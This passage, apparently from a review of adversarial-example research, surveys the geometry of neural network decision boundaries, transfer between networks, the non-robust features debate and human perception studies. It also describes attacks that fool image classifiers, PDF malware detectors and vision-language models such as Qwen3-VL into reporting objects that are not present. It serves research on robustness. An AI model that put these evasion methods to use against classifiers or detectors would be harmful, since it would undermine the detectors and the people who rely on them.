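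A failed search gives no such bound. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), who came from computer security, posed the problem the other way round in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which also dates from 2013 but went online in 2017. They fixed a maximum distance and used gradient descent to push the classifier's score as far as possible towards the wrong class. In a demonstration on MNIST, a linear classifier relabelled a 3 as a 7, although the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7.

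Biggio and colleagues ran their main test on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but only because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the descent stopped after a few steps. Adding a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files let it evade the same networks more often, which showed that the plain search had failed to find a boundary that was within reach.

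### What the search found in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues tested AlexNet on 64 photographs. The average distortion, measured as root-mean-square change per pixel, was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps between black and white. They randomly chose which examples to print. They also trained a car detector on the last layer of the YouTube-trained network known for its cat neuron, then used the search to make the detector miss cars it had recognised.

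The table gives the more detailed MNIST results. For each network, it lists the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, and the error on the same images when the researchers added random Gaussian noise instead. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training.

| Network | Error on unaltered images | Distortion found by the search (root-mean-square) | Error with noise of 0.1 | Error with noise of 0.3 |
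|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Sigmoid, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Sigmoid, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with a classifier on top | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

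Noise of 0.1 caused no errors in the two sigmoid networks, although it was larger than the changes that made them fail on every image. The linear classifier with strong weight decay needed the largest distortion, but it also mislabelled a fifth of the unaltered digits.

The sigmoid networks had learned these training images perfectly, which might have made them unusually resistant to noise on those images. Another experiment, on test images, removes most of this worry. Three sigmoid networks, each trained on half the data, mislabelled 2.0 to 2.1 per cent of unaltered test digits. Noise of 0.06 raised the error only to between 2.2 and 2.6 per cent, while directed changes of about the same size raised it to 100 per cent.

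Exact calculation also gives similarly short distances. Jordan and colleagues trained two small ReLU networks to tell ones from sevens and computed the true distance to the boundary for 128 images. The average Euclidean distances were 1.555 and 1.607, or about 0.056 and 0.057 per pixel. The match with the 2013 figures is partly a coincidence, because the networks were different and the task was easier than sorting all ten digits. But the result rules out the idea that such short distances come only from faulty searches.

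### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

For a digit image, a root-mean-square change of 0.058 is a Euclidean length of 28 × 0.058, or about 1.6. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel has a length of about 2.8. The noise moves the image further than the adversarial change but still leaves it on the same side of the boundary.

The direction of the change explains this. Let u be the unit vector pointing from the image to the nearest boundary, and suppose the boundary is flat. A change r then crosses it only if ⟨r, u⟩ is greater than 1.6. An adversarial change points along u, so a length just over 1.6 is enough. Noise is spread over 784 perpendicular directions, and its component along u is random, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, whichever way u points. To cross the boundary, this component would have to be more than 16 standard deviations above its mean, which happens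 less than once in 10^57 draws.

No practical amount of random testing would find this boundary, but a directed search can use the gradient to choose its direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the same reason why training on random noise does little to prevent adversarial examples. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the geometry, describes how this looks when a network's labels are plotted on a flat slice of input space through an image. The boundary usually appears far from the image in a randomly chosen slice, but close to it in a slice that contains the adversarial direction.

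Contrary to everyday intuition about space, randomly scattered points will almost never find a nearby boundary in high dimensions. In two dimensions, a line 1.6 centimetres from the centre of a circle with a radius of 2.8 centimetres cuts off about 15 per cent of the circle's area, so some random points would soon land beyond it. In 784 dimensions, a flat boundary at the same relative distance cuts off less than 10^-60 of the ball's volume.

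The assumption of local smoothness therefore has to be split into two claims. For practically every image tested, the search refutes the stronger claim that the network labels the whole surrounding ball correctly. The noise results support the weaker claim that it labels nearly all of the ball correctly. The distinction matters little in two or three dimensions, because a boundary that passes well inside a ball there always leaves a noticeable share of the ball on its far side.

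A flat boundary at the average distance from every image cannot explain all the figures in the table. For the smaller sigmoid network with noise of 0.3, such a boundary would be 5.4 standard deviations away, so only about three noisy digits in 100 million should cross it, but the network mislabelled 5 per cent. Some digits may lie much closer to a boundary than average, or the boundary may bend around them so that more directions lead to it. The search cannot distinguish between these explanations because it returns only one point for each image and target label.

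### Is the network's function discontinuous?

Szegedy and colleagues described the functions that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". A function is discontinuous where an arbitrarily small change in its input makes its output jump. The paper's own analysis shows that the scores behind a network's labels cannot jump in this way. The labels do jump at decision boundaries, but this is true of every classifier, including the simplest, so the description is uninformative if it refers to labels.

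The analysis uses Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much a function can stretch distances. Layer k has the bound L_k if, for every input x and change r,

‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + r)‖₂ ≤ L_k ‖r‖₂

For a layer of ReLUs, L_k is at most the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, because setting negative values to zero never moves two points further apart. A change that passes through several layers can grow by at most the product of their bounds. For AlexNet's eight layers of weights, the researchers calculated bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, whose product is about 790,000. The list leaves out the layers that normalise contrast, but those have finite bounds too. The scores are therefore continuous, although the bound allows them to change very steeply.

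Such a bound gives the same kind of guarantee as the one for kernel classifiers. If the top label's score leads every other score by at least m, no change shorter than m/(√2 · L) can alter the label. With a lead of 10 and L = 790,000, for example, the guaranteed radius is about 0.000009. The guarantee is sound but far too weak to be useful, since AlexNet's average distortion of 0.0065 is a Euclidean length of about 2.5 in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

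The product is so large partly because it combines the worst case from every layer, but the direction that one layer stretches most is often not the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, while the next layer doubles the second and leaves the first alone. Each has a bound of 2, so the product is 4, but together they only double every vector. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds would rule them out. Tighter estimates can come much closer to the true distance. In one of the networks that told ones from sevens, a Lipschitz method called Fast-Lip guaranteed an average distance of 1.289, compared with the exact figure of 1.555.

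The bounds therefore allow instability, and the search provides evidence that it occurs. A classifier can have a decision boundary close to an image even when its scores vary smoothly. The linear classifier with weak weight decay failed at a distortion of 0.062, almost the same as the sigmoid networks. Goodfellow and colleagues later based an explanation of adversarial examples on this kind of linearity.

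### Could adversarial examples be like the rational numbers?

Szegedy and colleagues wondered how a network could generalise well and still have a misclassified image next to almost every test image. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling seldom hits. They suggested in their closing discussion that the set of such inputs might be extremely improbable yet dense, "much like the rational numbers".

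A set is dense if every ball contains some of its members. The rational numbers, or fractions, are dense in the number line, but a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned the analogy between adversarial examples and rational numbers into an explicit classifier. It is meant to separate positive from negative numbers, but it gives every rational number the wrong sign and every irrational number the right one. It has zero probability of misclassifying a randomly drawn test number, yet every test number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin asked why a network would learn such a strange rule.

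A ReLU network cannot learn it, because none of its decision regions can be both dense and small:

1. The network's blocks are finite in number, because N ReLUs have at most 2^N patterns of being on or off.
2. The scores are linear inside a block, so the inputs for which label l scores at least as high as every other label satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. They form a flat-sided solid that includes its own surface.
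3. The full region for l, including ties, is a finite collection of these solids. Jordan and colleagues prove that decision regions have this structure.
4. Any point that the region approaches arbitrarily closely must belong to one of the solids, because there are finitely many of them and each includes its surface.
5. If the region were dense in some ball, it would approach every point of the ball arbitrarily closely, and would therefore contain the whole ball.

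This conclusion doesn't apply to the rational numbers because they consist of infinitely many separate points. A finite number of solids can't be scattered in the same way.

This proof does not cover the MNIST networks of 2013, because their sigmoid units are curved. Their scores are still continuous, though, so every correctly labelled image off the boundary has a small ball around it with no adversarial examples. The Lipschitz bounds give a minimum size for this ball. The comparison with the rational numbers, read literally, therefore conflicts with the stability analysis in the same paper.

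The wrong regions could still be very fine pockets, though not infinitely fine ones, because the proof allows the number of blocks to be astronomically large and the guaranteed ball to be extremely small. Evidence about this possibility has to come from measurement. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along one adversarial direction and recorded the network's scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over long stretches of the line. They concluded that adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions. They also argued that isolated pockets would make it hard to explain why an example made for one network often causes errors in another. One line through one digit is weak evidence about a space of 784 dimensions, but the long stretches of wrong labels are the opposite of what we would expect from fine pockets.

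Random noise rarely produces adversarial examples, but that isn't evidence for pockets either. In the earlier calculation, the region beyond the flat boundary is enormous, yet noise around the image almost never reaches it. Szegedy and colleagues were right that adversarial examples are close to test images and that random sampling seldom finds them, but both facts are compatible with very simple regions.

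### Do current models still have adversarial examples?

Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way still fail almost completely under adversarial attack. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report a network that labels 94.78 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but whose accuracy falls to zero when an attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255. Measured robust accuracy is normally only an upper limit, since a stronger attack might lower it further, but it cannot fall below zero. The researchers also describe CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with text, as vulnerable. They believe networks are still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work on the problem.

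An attack on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in ordinary text, has to change a whole set of answers instead of one label. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tested two of these models, Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, on 469 pairs of photographs. They altered the first photograph in each pair until the model's internal representation of it resembled that of the second. They counted an attack as a complete success only if the model named the second photograph's main object, confirmed that this object was present, and denied that the original object was there.

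With no pixel changed by more than 4/255, the attack met this standard for 38.2 per cent of pairs on Qwen3-VL and 33.0 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL. In about 80 per cent of pairs, each model at least confirmed that the false object was present. For short videos, the attack fully succeeded in 35.9 per cent of cases on Qwen3-VL with a limit of 1/255, which lets each pixel value in the file move by only one step up or down. The root-mean-square change is therefore at most 0.0039, smaller than AlexNet's average of 0.0065 in 2013.

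Earlier attacks had achieved little at 4/255 or below, so these models looked robust to such small changes. Zhang and colleagues adapted one of the earlier methods for comparison, and against Qwen3-VL it never succeeded on every image, even at 16/255. The models had seemed robust because the search was weak, as with the PDF classifiers of 2013. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also concludes that current models remain vulnerable, after an attack that used only the part of the model that processes images.

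Zhang and colleagues had full access to the models' weights and did not require the altered images to survive compression or to fool other models. Their figures therefore measure how close the misread images are, not how easily an outsider could attack a deployed product. They also found many intermediate cases, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot produce. The model often merged the two photographs into one plausible scene. In one case counted as a complete success, the original showed a dog on sunlit stone steps, and the model described the tabby cat from the second photograph lying on those steps.

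## Comparing networks with one another and with people

An adversarial example locates a decision boundary of one network. Training starts from random weights, so a second run might leave the boundary somewhere else. Researchers check this by making adversarial examples for one network and counting how many another network also mislabels, which is called measuring transfer.

### Examples made for one network and tested on another

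Szegedy and colleagues ran this check on the three sigmoid networks that had each learned from half of the MNIST training images. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had hidden layers of different sizes. Network C had the same design as A and learned from the second half. The researchers altered the test digits until one network mislabelled all of them, then gave the altered digits to the other two. They repeated the test after enlarging every change to a root-mean-square distortion of 0.1.

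| Examples made for | Tested on | Error at minimal distortion (about 0.06) | Error at distortion 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |

At minimal distortion, the transfer effect was small and uneven. Examples made for A raised C's error to only 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of about the same size. A's examples fooled B four times as often as B's fooled A. An experiment with networks of more varied designs gave equally uneven results. Examples made for the smaller sigmoid network gave the linear classifier with strong weight decay an error of 21.1 per cent, almost the same as its 21.2 per cent on unaltered digits.

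The enlarged changes transferred far better. C's error on A's examples rose to 43 per cent, while noise of 0.1 produced only 2.7 per cent. The search method explains much of the improvement, because it stops as soon as it crosses the first network's boundary. A second network's boundary will usually be a little further away in that direction, because the search fits the direction to the first network. Two boundaries can therefore be close together even when minimal changes transfer poorly.

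In the table, nearly all enlarged examples transferred between A and B, which were trained on the same images. Between networks with no training images in common, 22 to 50 per cent transferred. The particular training images therefore strongly affect where a boundary runs, but something that both halves of the training data share must affect it too.

### Measuring the gap between two boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, directly measured how close two models' decision boundaries are. They started from a test digit, moved in a straight line in steps of 0.05 (Euclidean length), and recorded the distance at which each model first changed its label. The difference between the two distances is the gap between the boundaries in that direction. They tried three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test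 digit with another label, and towards a random point that the model put in another class.

For a neural network on MNIST, the decision boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. On these averages, a change about a fifth larger than the minimum would reach both boundaries. Boundaries were also close together in the other two directions, for most pairs of models, including a neural network paired with a linear classifier, and on a collection of Android malware. The main exception was a support vector machine, whose adversarial directions led to much larger gaps between boundaries. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from correctly labeled adversarial examples, widened the gap from 0.32 to 0.63, which was still too small to stop transfer at the distortion of 5 that Tramèr and colleagues used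 in their attacks.

They also asked how many independent directions lead from one image to a wrong label. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance d, and changes may have length ε. A change crosses the boundary if its component along the shortest path is at least d. For a set of k mutually perpendicular changes, Pythagoras' theorem limits the squares of these components, as shares of ε², to a total of 1. Each share must be at least (d/ε)², so

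k ≤ (ε/d)²

Tramèr and colleagues proved that this many directions can always be found, up to the number of pixels. They used the construction to propose directions, then tested these on real networks. With changes of length 5, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled one fully connected network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a second. Random mixtures of the directions, again of length 5, fooled the first network 99 per cent of the time and the second 89 per cent. For two convolutional networks, they found an average of only 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 were shared.

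The count of about 25 shared directions mainly reflects how large the permitted change is compared with the distance to the boundary, not the number of separate weaknesses. A single flat boundary at distance 1 allows 25 directions of length 5, but only 6 if the length is halved. A length of 5 is a root-mean-square change of 0.18 on a digit, about three times the distortion reported in 2013. The mixtures are better evidence because they show that the wrong labels fill a continuous region that the two networks largely share.

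Tramèr and colleagues also altered images without using a network. They averaged all the threes and all the sevens in MNIST, then moved each digit a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. Accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent for a linear classifier, from 99.3 to 43 per cent for a fully connected network, and from 99.9 to 76 per cent for a convolutional network. People could still read the digits, although some contained a faint trace of the other one. The direction was computed from the data alone, yet it crossed the decision boundaries of all three models.

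### When examples do not transfer

Two accurate models can both be fragile without sharing their adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues modified images of handwritten 3s and 7s so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear classifier cannot use this clue, because neither pixel alone is informative about the label. A quadratic classifier can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product always identifies the digit. On the original images, more than 60 per cent of adversarial examples transferred between these two kinds of model. On the modified images, flipping the sign of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic model, and the changes that fooled the linear model did not affect the quadratic one. The researchers had to combine the two changes to fool both.

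A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports that on ImageNet photographs, examples that only need to cause some error transfer between networks much better than examples aimed at a particular wrong label. Networks seem to be more alike in where the region for "dog" ends than in which region lies beyond it. Attackers can improve transfer by making one change that fools several networks at once.

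It is also possible to search for changes that do not transfer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained one target network on CIFAR-10 and ten others of the same design from different random weights. He then looked for a small change r that minimised

loss(f, x + r, t) + average of loss(fᵢ, x + r, y)

The first term pushes the target network f towards the wrong label t, while the second keeps the ten other networks fᵢ on the correct label y. With no pixel value changed by more than 8/255, the resulting images fooled the target network 98.6 per cent of the time but made a newly trained network output t only 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples transferred 52.1 per cent of the time. When the limit was instead a Euclidean length of 2.5, the transfer rates were 1.7 per cent for this method and 82.5 per cent for the ordinary one.

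The new network was not used in the search, so the ten networks must have represented whatever separately trained networks have in common. Near most images, then, a network shares some stretches of its boundary with other networks and has others of its own. An ordinary search tends to find the shared stretches, or at least directions that cross both kinds.

### Training on the changes alone

If networks share boundaries because of something in the data, the adversarial changes themselves should contain information about the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this by training a new network on images whose visible content did not match their labels:

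1. They trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to a particular other class.
3. They changed the image slightly until the network gave it the target label. The Euclidean distortion was at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value in root-mean-square terms.
4. They relabelled the image with the target class, so that a picture that plainly showed a dog might now carry the label "cat".
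5. They trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled images and nothing else.
6. They tested it on unaltered test images with their ordinary, correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

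Guessing would give 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more surprising because the visible content is misleading. If the rule labels every dog "cat", a network that learned from what people see would call every dog in the test set a cat and get almost everything wrong. To recognise real cats, the network must have learned from the small changes to the training images, and images of real cats must contain the same patterns.

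Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful but non-robust features. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature h is useful if the average of y · h(x) is positive, which means h tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image. Ordinary training rewards a network for agreeing with the labels, whether or not the features it uses are robust.

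A feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose every cat image contains a fixed pattern of tiny shifts, 0.01 up or down at each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, and every dog image contains the reverse pattern. All other variation is random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value. The pattern is too faint to see, but averaging over all the values reduces the random part to about 0.0018, so the pattern identifies the animal almost without error. Changing each value by 0.02 can replace the cat pattern with the dog pattern. Variation in real photographs is less simple, but the example shows why a classifier might place its boundary so close to the images, since doing so would make it more accurate.

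The same idea predicts which networks should share adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Five designs is a small sample, but this is the expected result if adversarial examples transfer because networks share non-robust features.

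### Objections to the retraining experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a small change can also slightly strengthen visible features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them, but the shift creates a weak correlation that a network could learn from. To measure this effect, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a linear model on those features alone. After training on the random-target images, it reached 23.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88 per cent, but Ilyas and colleagues report that figure for ImageNet, and they report 63.3 per cent for CIFAR-10. The leak could therefore account for more of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. On the fixed-rule images, the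 same features gave only 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so Goh accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of that result.

Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his non-transferring changes, and the new network learned nothing useful from them. For changes of up to 8/255, it gave 2.5 per cent of clean test images the correct label and 75.9 per cent the shifted label, as one would expect if it had learned from the visible content. With ordinary adversarial examples, the figures were 23.7 and 40.4 per cent, so the network had learned more from the visible content than from the hidden patterns. The order reversed when he limited the Euclidean length of the changes instead, with 33.2 per cent correct labels and 27.3 per cent shifted ones. The strength of the original result therefore depends on how one makes the changes.

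He also built a classification problem in which fragility cannot come from a useful pattern. Each image was entirely black (pixel value −1) or entirely white (+1) apart from a little noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A linear classifier can tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel value. A ResNet18 trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels gave a different answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

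Eric Wallace raised a different objection, that the second network may be copying the first through the labels and images the first produced. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot be reconstructing the first one's weights. It could still be copying the features the first one uses, but they regard this as a restatement of their own hypothesis. If those features were useless on new images, a copy of them would be useless too. This answer seems right as far as it goes, since the test images are unaltered and people labeled them.

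Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought his experiment supported their view, because the changes that failed to transfer were the same ones from which a new network learned nothing. There is good evidence for their remaining, narrower claim that some adversarial examples depend on patterns that help classify ordinary images, so removing a network's mistakes would not remove those examples.

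### Whether people respond to the same changes

Experiments with human participants show some overlap between the features networks use and those people can see. The retraining result is often summarized more strongly, as showing that networks use features people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the retraining experiment, suggests that human vision may lack the acuity for these features, or that people may be unable to grasp patterns spread over a whole image.

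In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, participants reliably guessed which labels a machine would give to a wide range of adversarial images. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement between people and machines was weak and variable. It attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial clues, and under tighter controls it fell to near chance. Many of the images were also unlike the examples of 2013, because they were synthetic shapes and textures or photographs with obvious alterations.

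In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, some with an added layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. The same changes fooled two other networks between 57 and 89 per cent of the time. Then 38 people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The largest change to any pixel was 32 of 255 steps, which people could notice but which did not normally alter what they saw when they had time to look.

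As a control, the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped changes had the same size and texture but hardly affected the networks. For cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on unaltered ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on adversarial images than on control images. In another condition, neither answer participants could choose was correct. For example, they might have to label an aeroplane altered towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted label significantly more often than half the time, which a loss of image quality alone would not explain.

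Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that errors were 4 to 9 percentage points higher on adversarial images than on control images. Their first experiment has the same participant numbers as the 2018 study and apparently uses the same data, so it is not a replication. They also acknowledged that large changes might hide the parts of an image that people need. A separate group with unlimited time still made errors on 13.5 per cent of adversarial images and 8.9 per cent of the controls.

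Their later experiments used small changes and set no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The largest change to any pixel was between 2 and 16 steps. In the most informative version, with 389 participants, the photograph showed something outside both of the classes being tested, such as an omelette, and the researchers altered one copy towards the first class and the other towards the second. The class named in the question alternated between blocks, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy could not produce the result.

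Participants chose the copy that the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance across all distortions. With a limit of 2 steps, they chose it 52 per cent of the time, while a network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3 per cent. The human effect is reliable but small, and the task magnifies it by removing every other reason to prefer one copy. When participants classified a single altered image instead, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

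"Imperceptible" is therefore too strong a word for many adversarial changes, and it is safer to say that they don't change the label people give an image. AlexNet's average distortion in 2013 was about 1.7 steps, which is in the range where people's choices can shift slightly. Such shifts also weaken the idea that networks and people use entirely separate features. Veerabadran and colleagues think both are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, partly because two very different network designs produced changes that influenced people. Participants preferred the changes from a self-attention network, which compares distant parts of an image, to those from a convolutional one at rates 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. The self-attention changes followed the edges in the photographs more closely, so some of what people responded to may have been faint but ordinary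 visible structure.

### What shared boundaries say about their cause

When adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate images, it is very unlikely that all nearby boundaries are accidents of one training run. Transfer does not identify the cause, however, because the networks tested in 2013 still shared a source of images, a training method and a general design. Two networks that represent the same features in too few dimensions might overlap them in similar ways, which could also make examples transfer.

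Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that training data affects robustness, because it changed the training images but kept the training method the same. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded the same way to both. The new images mainly contained the features that this robust network used. Networks trained on them in the ordinary way were much more robust on the unaltered test set than networks trained on the original images. A network's fragility therefore does not depend only on its design and training method, though these may still determine which patterns it learns from a given set of images.

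The kind of regularity that the shared boundaries follow is less certain. The retraining experiment shows that the patterns predict labels on CIFAR-10's test images, which come from the same collection as the training images. A pattern could predict the label "cat" because real cats have it or because of how people photographed, shrank and compressed the pictures. Two networks would learn the pattern in either case, and their adversarial examples would transfer equally well.

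## Measuring where the boundaries of trained networks run

An altered image that fools two networks lies beyond a boundary of each, but it doesn't show the size or shape of the regions it has entered. Each region could be a small bubble beside the original image or extend across much of input space. Goodfellow and colleagues took measurements along a single line through an image of a handwritten 4, and their results suggested that the regions are broad. Later researchers measured planes, clouds of random points, paths between images and subspaces of up to 50 dimensions. In 2026 one group also tried to measure regions across all of input space, although its best-known figure depends heavily on where the search starts.

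### Slices and noise around adversarial images

Warde-Farley and Goodfellow extended the line to a plane in their 2016 chapter *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*. One axis runs from an image in an adversarial direction, and the other is perpendicular to it (*DeepAdversaries*, 2021). Every point in the plane is an image, and colouring each point by the label the network gives it produces a picture like stained glass, which is why it is called a "church window plot". Work of this kind suggests that the neighbours of an adversarial example are often adversarial too, according to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026).

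A slice can show that a region is wide, because any patch that is connected in the plane is also connected in input space. It cannot show that two regions are separate, because patches that look separate in the plane may join outside it, like the prongs of a fork cut crosswise. The picture also depends on the choice of plane, so *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows several slices through the same CIFAR-10 image.

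Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used random noise to probe the space around images in all directions at once. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear one for MNIST, a convolutional network for MNIST, and OverFeat, a large convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. They added noise to each adversarial image and its original, 100 times at each strength, and recorded the labels. They needed considerably stronger noise to push the adversarial images completely out of the adversarial region than the distortion that had moved them into it. The originals were much more stable than the adversarial images. For OverFeat, the noisy copies of an image at a given strength nearly always either all kept its label or all lost it.

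The result rules out very small pockets, since noise longer than a pocket's radius would have moved nearly every copy out of it. But it doesn't show how large the regions are. An OverFeat image has 146,523 values, so noise as long as the distortion typically moves the image towards a given flat boundary by only 1/383 of that length. An adversarial image past the boundary by just 1 per cent of the distortion's length would therefore keep its label in almost every trial.

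If adding noise to an adversarial image returns it to the correct label, that is not evidence that the image lay in a small pocket. The linear classifier has flat boundaries and therefore broad regions, yet weak noise returned more of its adversarial images to the correct label than it did of the convolutional network's. The linear classifier's images were probably closer to the boundary.

The 2013 figures left open whether errors in noise come from a few images that happen to lie near a boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports the error rate around each CIFAR-10 test image separately, for networks trained on noisy images. Most of the images had many errors around them, so a few images could not account for the total.

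### Paths through a decision region

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested whether all the images with one label belong to a single connected region. They looked for a path between two such images that never left the region:

1. Try the straight line between the two images, checking the label at sampled points along it.
2. If the line leaves the region, take its midpoint. If the midpoint has a different label, find the smallest change that gives it the required one, and move it there.
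3. Treat the two halves of the path in the same way, and continue until every sampled point has the required label.

The experiment used CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and tested 1,000 pairs of images in each of three conditions. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs with the same label. In the second, one of the two was an adversarial image that showed something else but received the same label. In the third, one was random noise altered until the network gave it that label. For every pair, the method found a path from one image to the other along which the label stayed the same. An adversarial image labeled "puma" is therefore connected to real photographs of pumas through images that the network also labels "puma".

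The regions were connected but not convex, so a straight line between two points in a region can leave it. A random mixture of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80 per cent of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

An isolated pocket would have no such path out of it, so the second condition is good evidence against pockets as the usual explanation of adversarial examples. It is weaker evidence that the regions are broad. The connections could be narrow, and a thin strip of another label could fall between two sampled points. The second step of the method is itself an adversarial search, so the paths could pass through many images that no person would call a puma. If the puma region comes close to almost every point in input space, a small correction will usually bring a path back into it. This would also explain why the paths Fawzi and colleagues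 found were nearly straight.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

A connected region can still have a very crumpled boundary. Curvature measures how quickly a boundary bends, and it affects how far an attacker must move an image in a given direction to cross the boundary. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1 from an image, and consider a line from the image at 45 degrees to the shortest path. If the boundary is flat, the line reaches it at distance 1.41. If the boundary curls around the image like a circle of radius 2, the line reaches it at 1.16. If it curls away from the image with the same radius, the line misses it. Here, curvature is positive when the boundary curls around the image and negative when it curls away.

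A surface in many dimensions can bend differently in each direction. Its principal curvatures measure how much it bends along a set of perpendicular directions within the surface. The first is the direction in which the surface bends most, the second is the direction perpendicular to the first in which it bends most, and so on. The principal curvatures of a sphere of radius r all equal 1/r. The boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat facets and has no curvature except at the creases between them. Researchers therefore either measure bending over a small finite distance or train a network with a smooth activation function.

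Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of two convolutional networks' decision boundaries at the point nearest each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Nearly all the curvatures were close to zero, and the boundary curved strongly in only a few directions. Many of these directions were the same from image to image. When they collected such directions from 100 training images, the boundaries near unseen images also curved strongly along them. The leading directions looked like small striped patches, similar to the edge filters in a network's first layer.

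They then tested whether adversarial changes lie along these shared directions. The first 200 directions span a subspace with about 6.5 per cent of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The table shows how much of each kind of change lies in this subspace, as a share of the change's Euclidean length.

| Kind of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.10 | 0.09 |
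| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |

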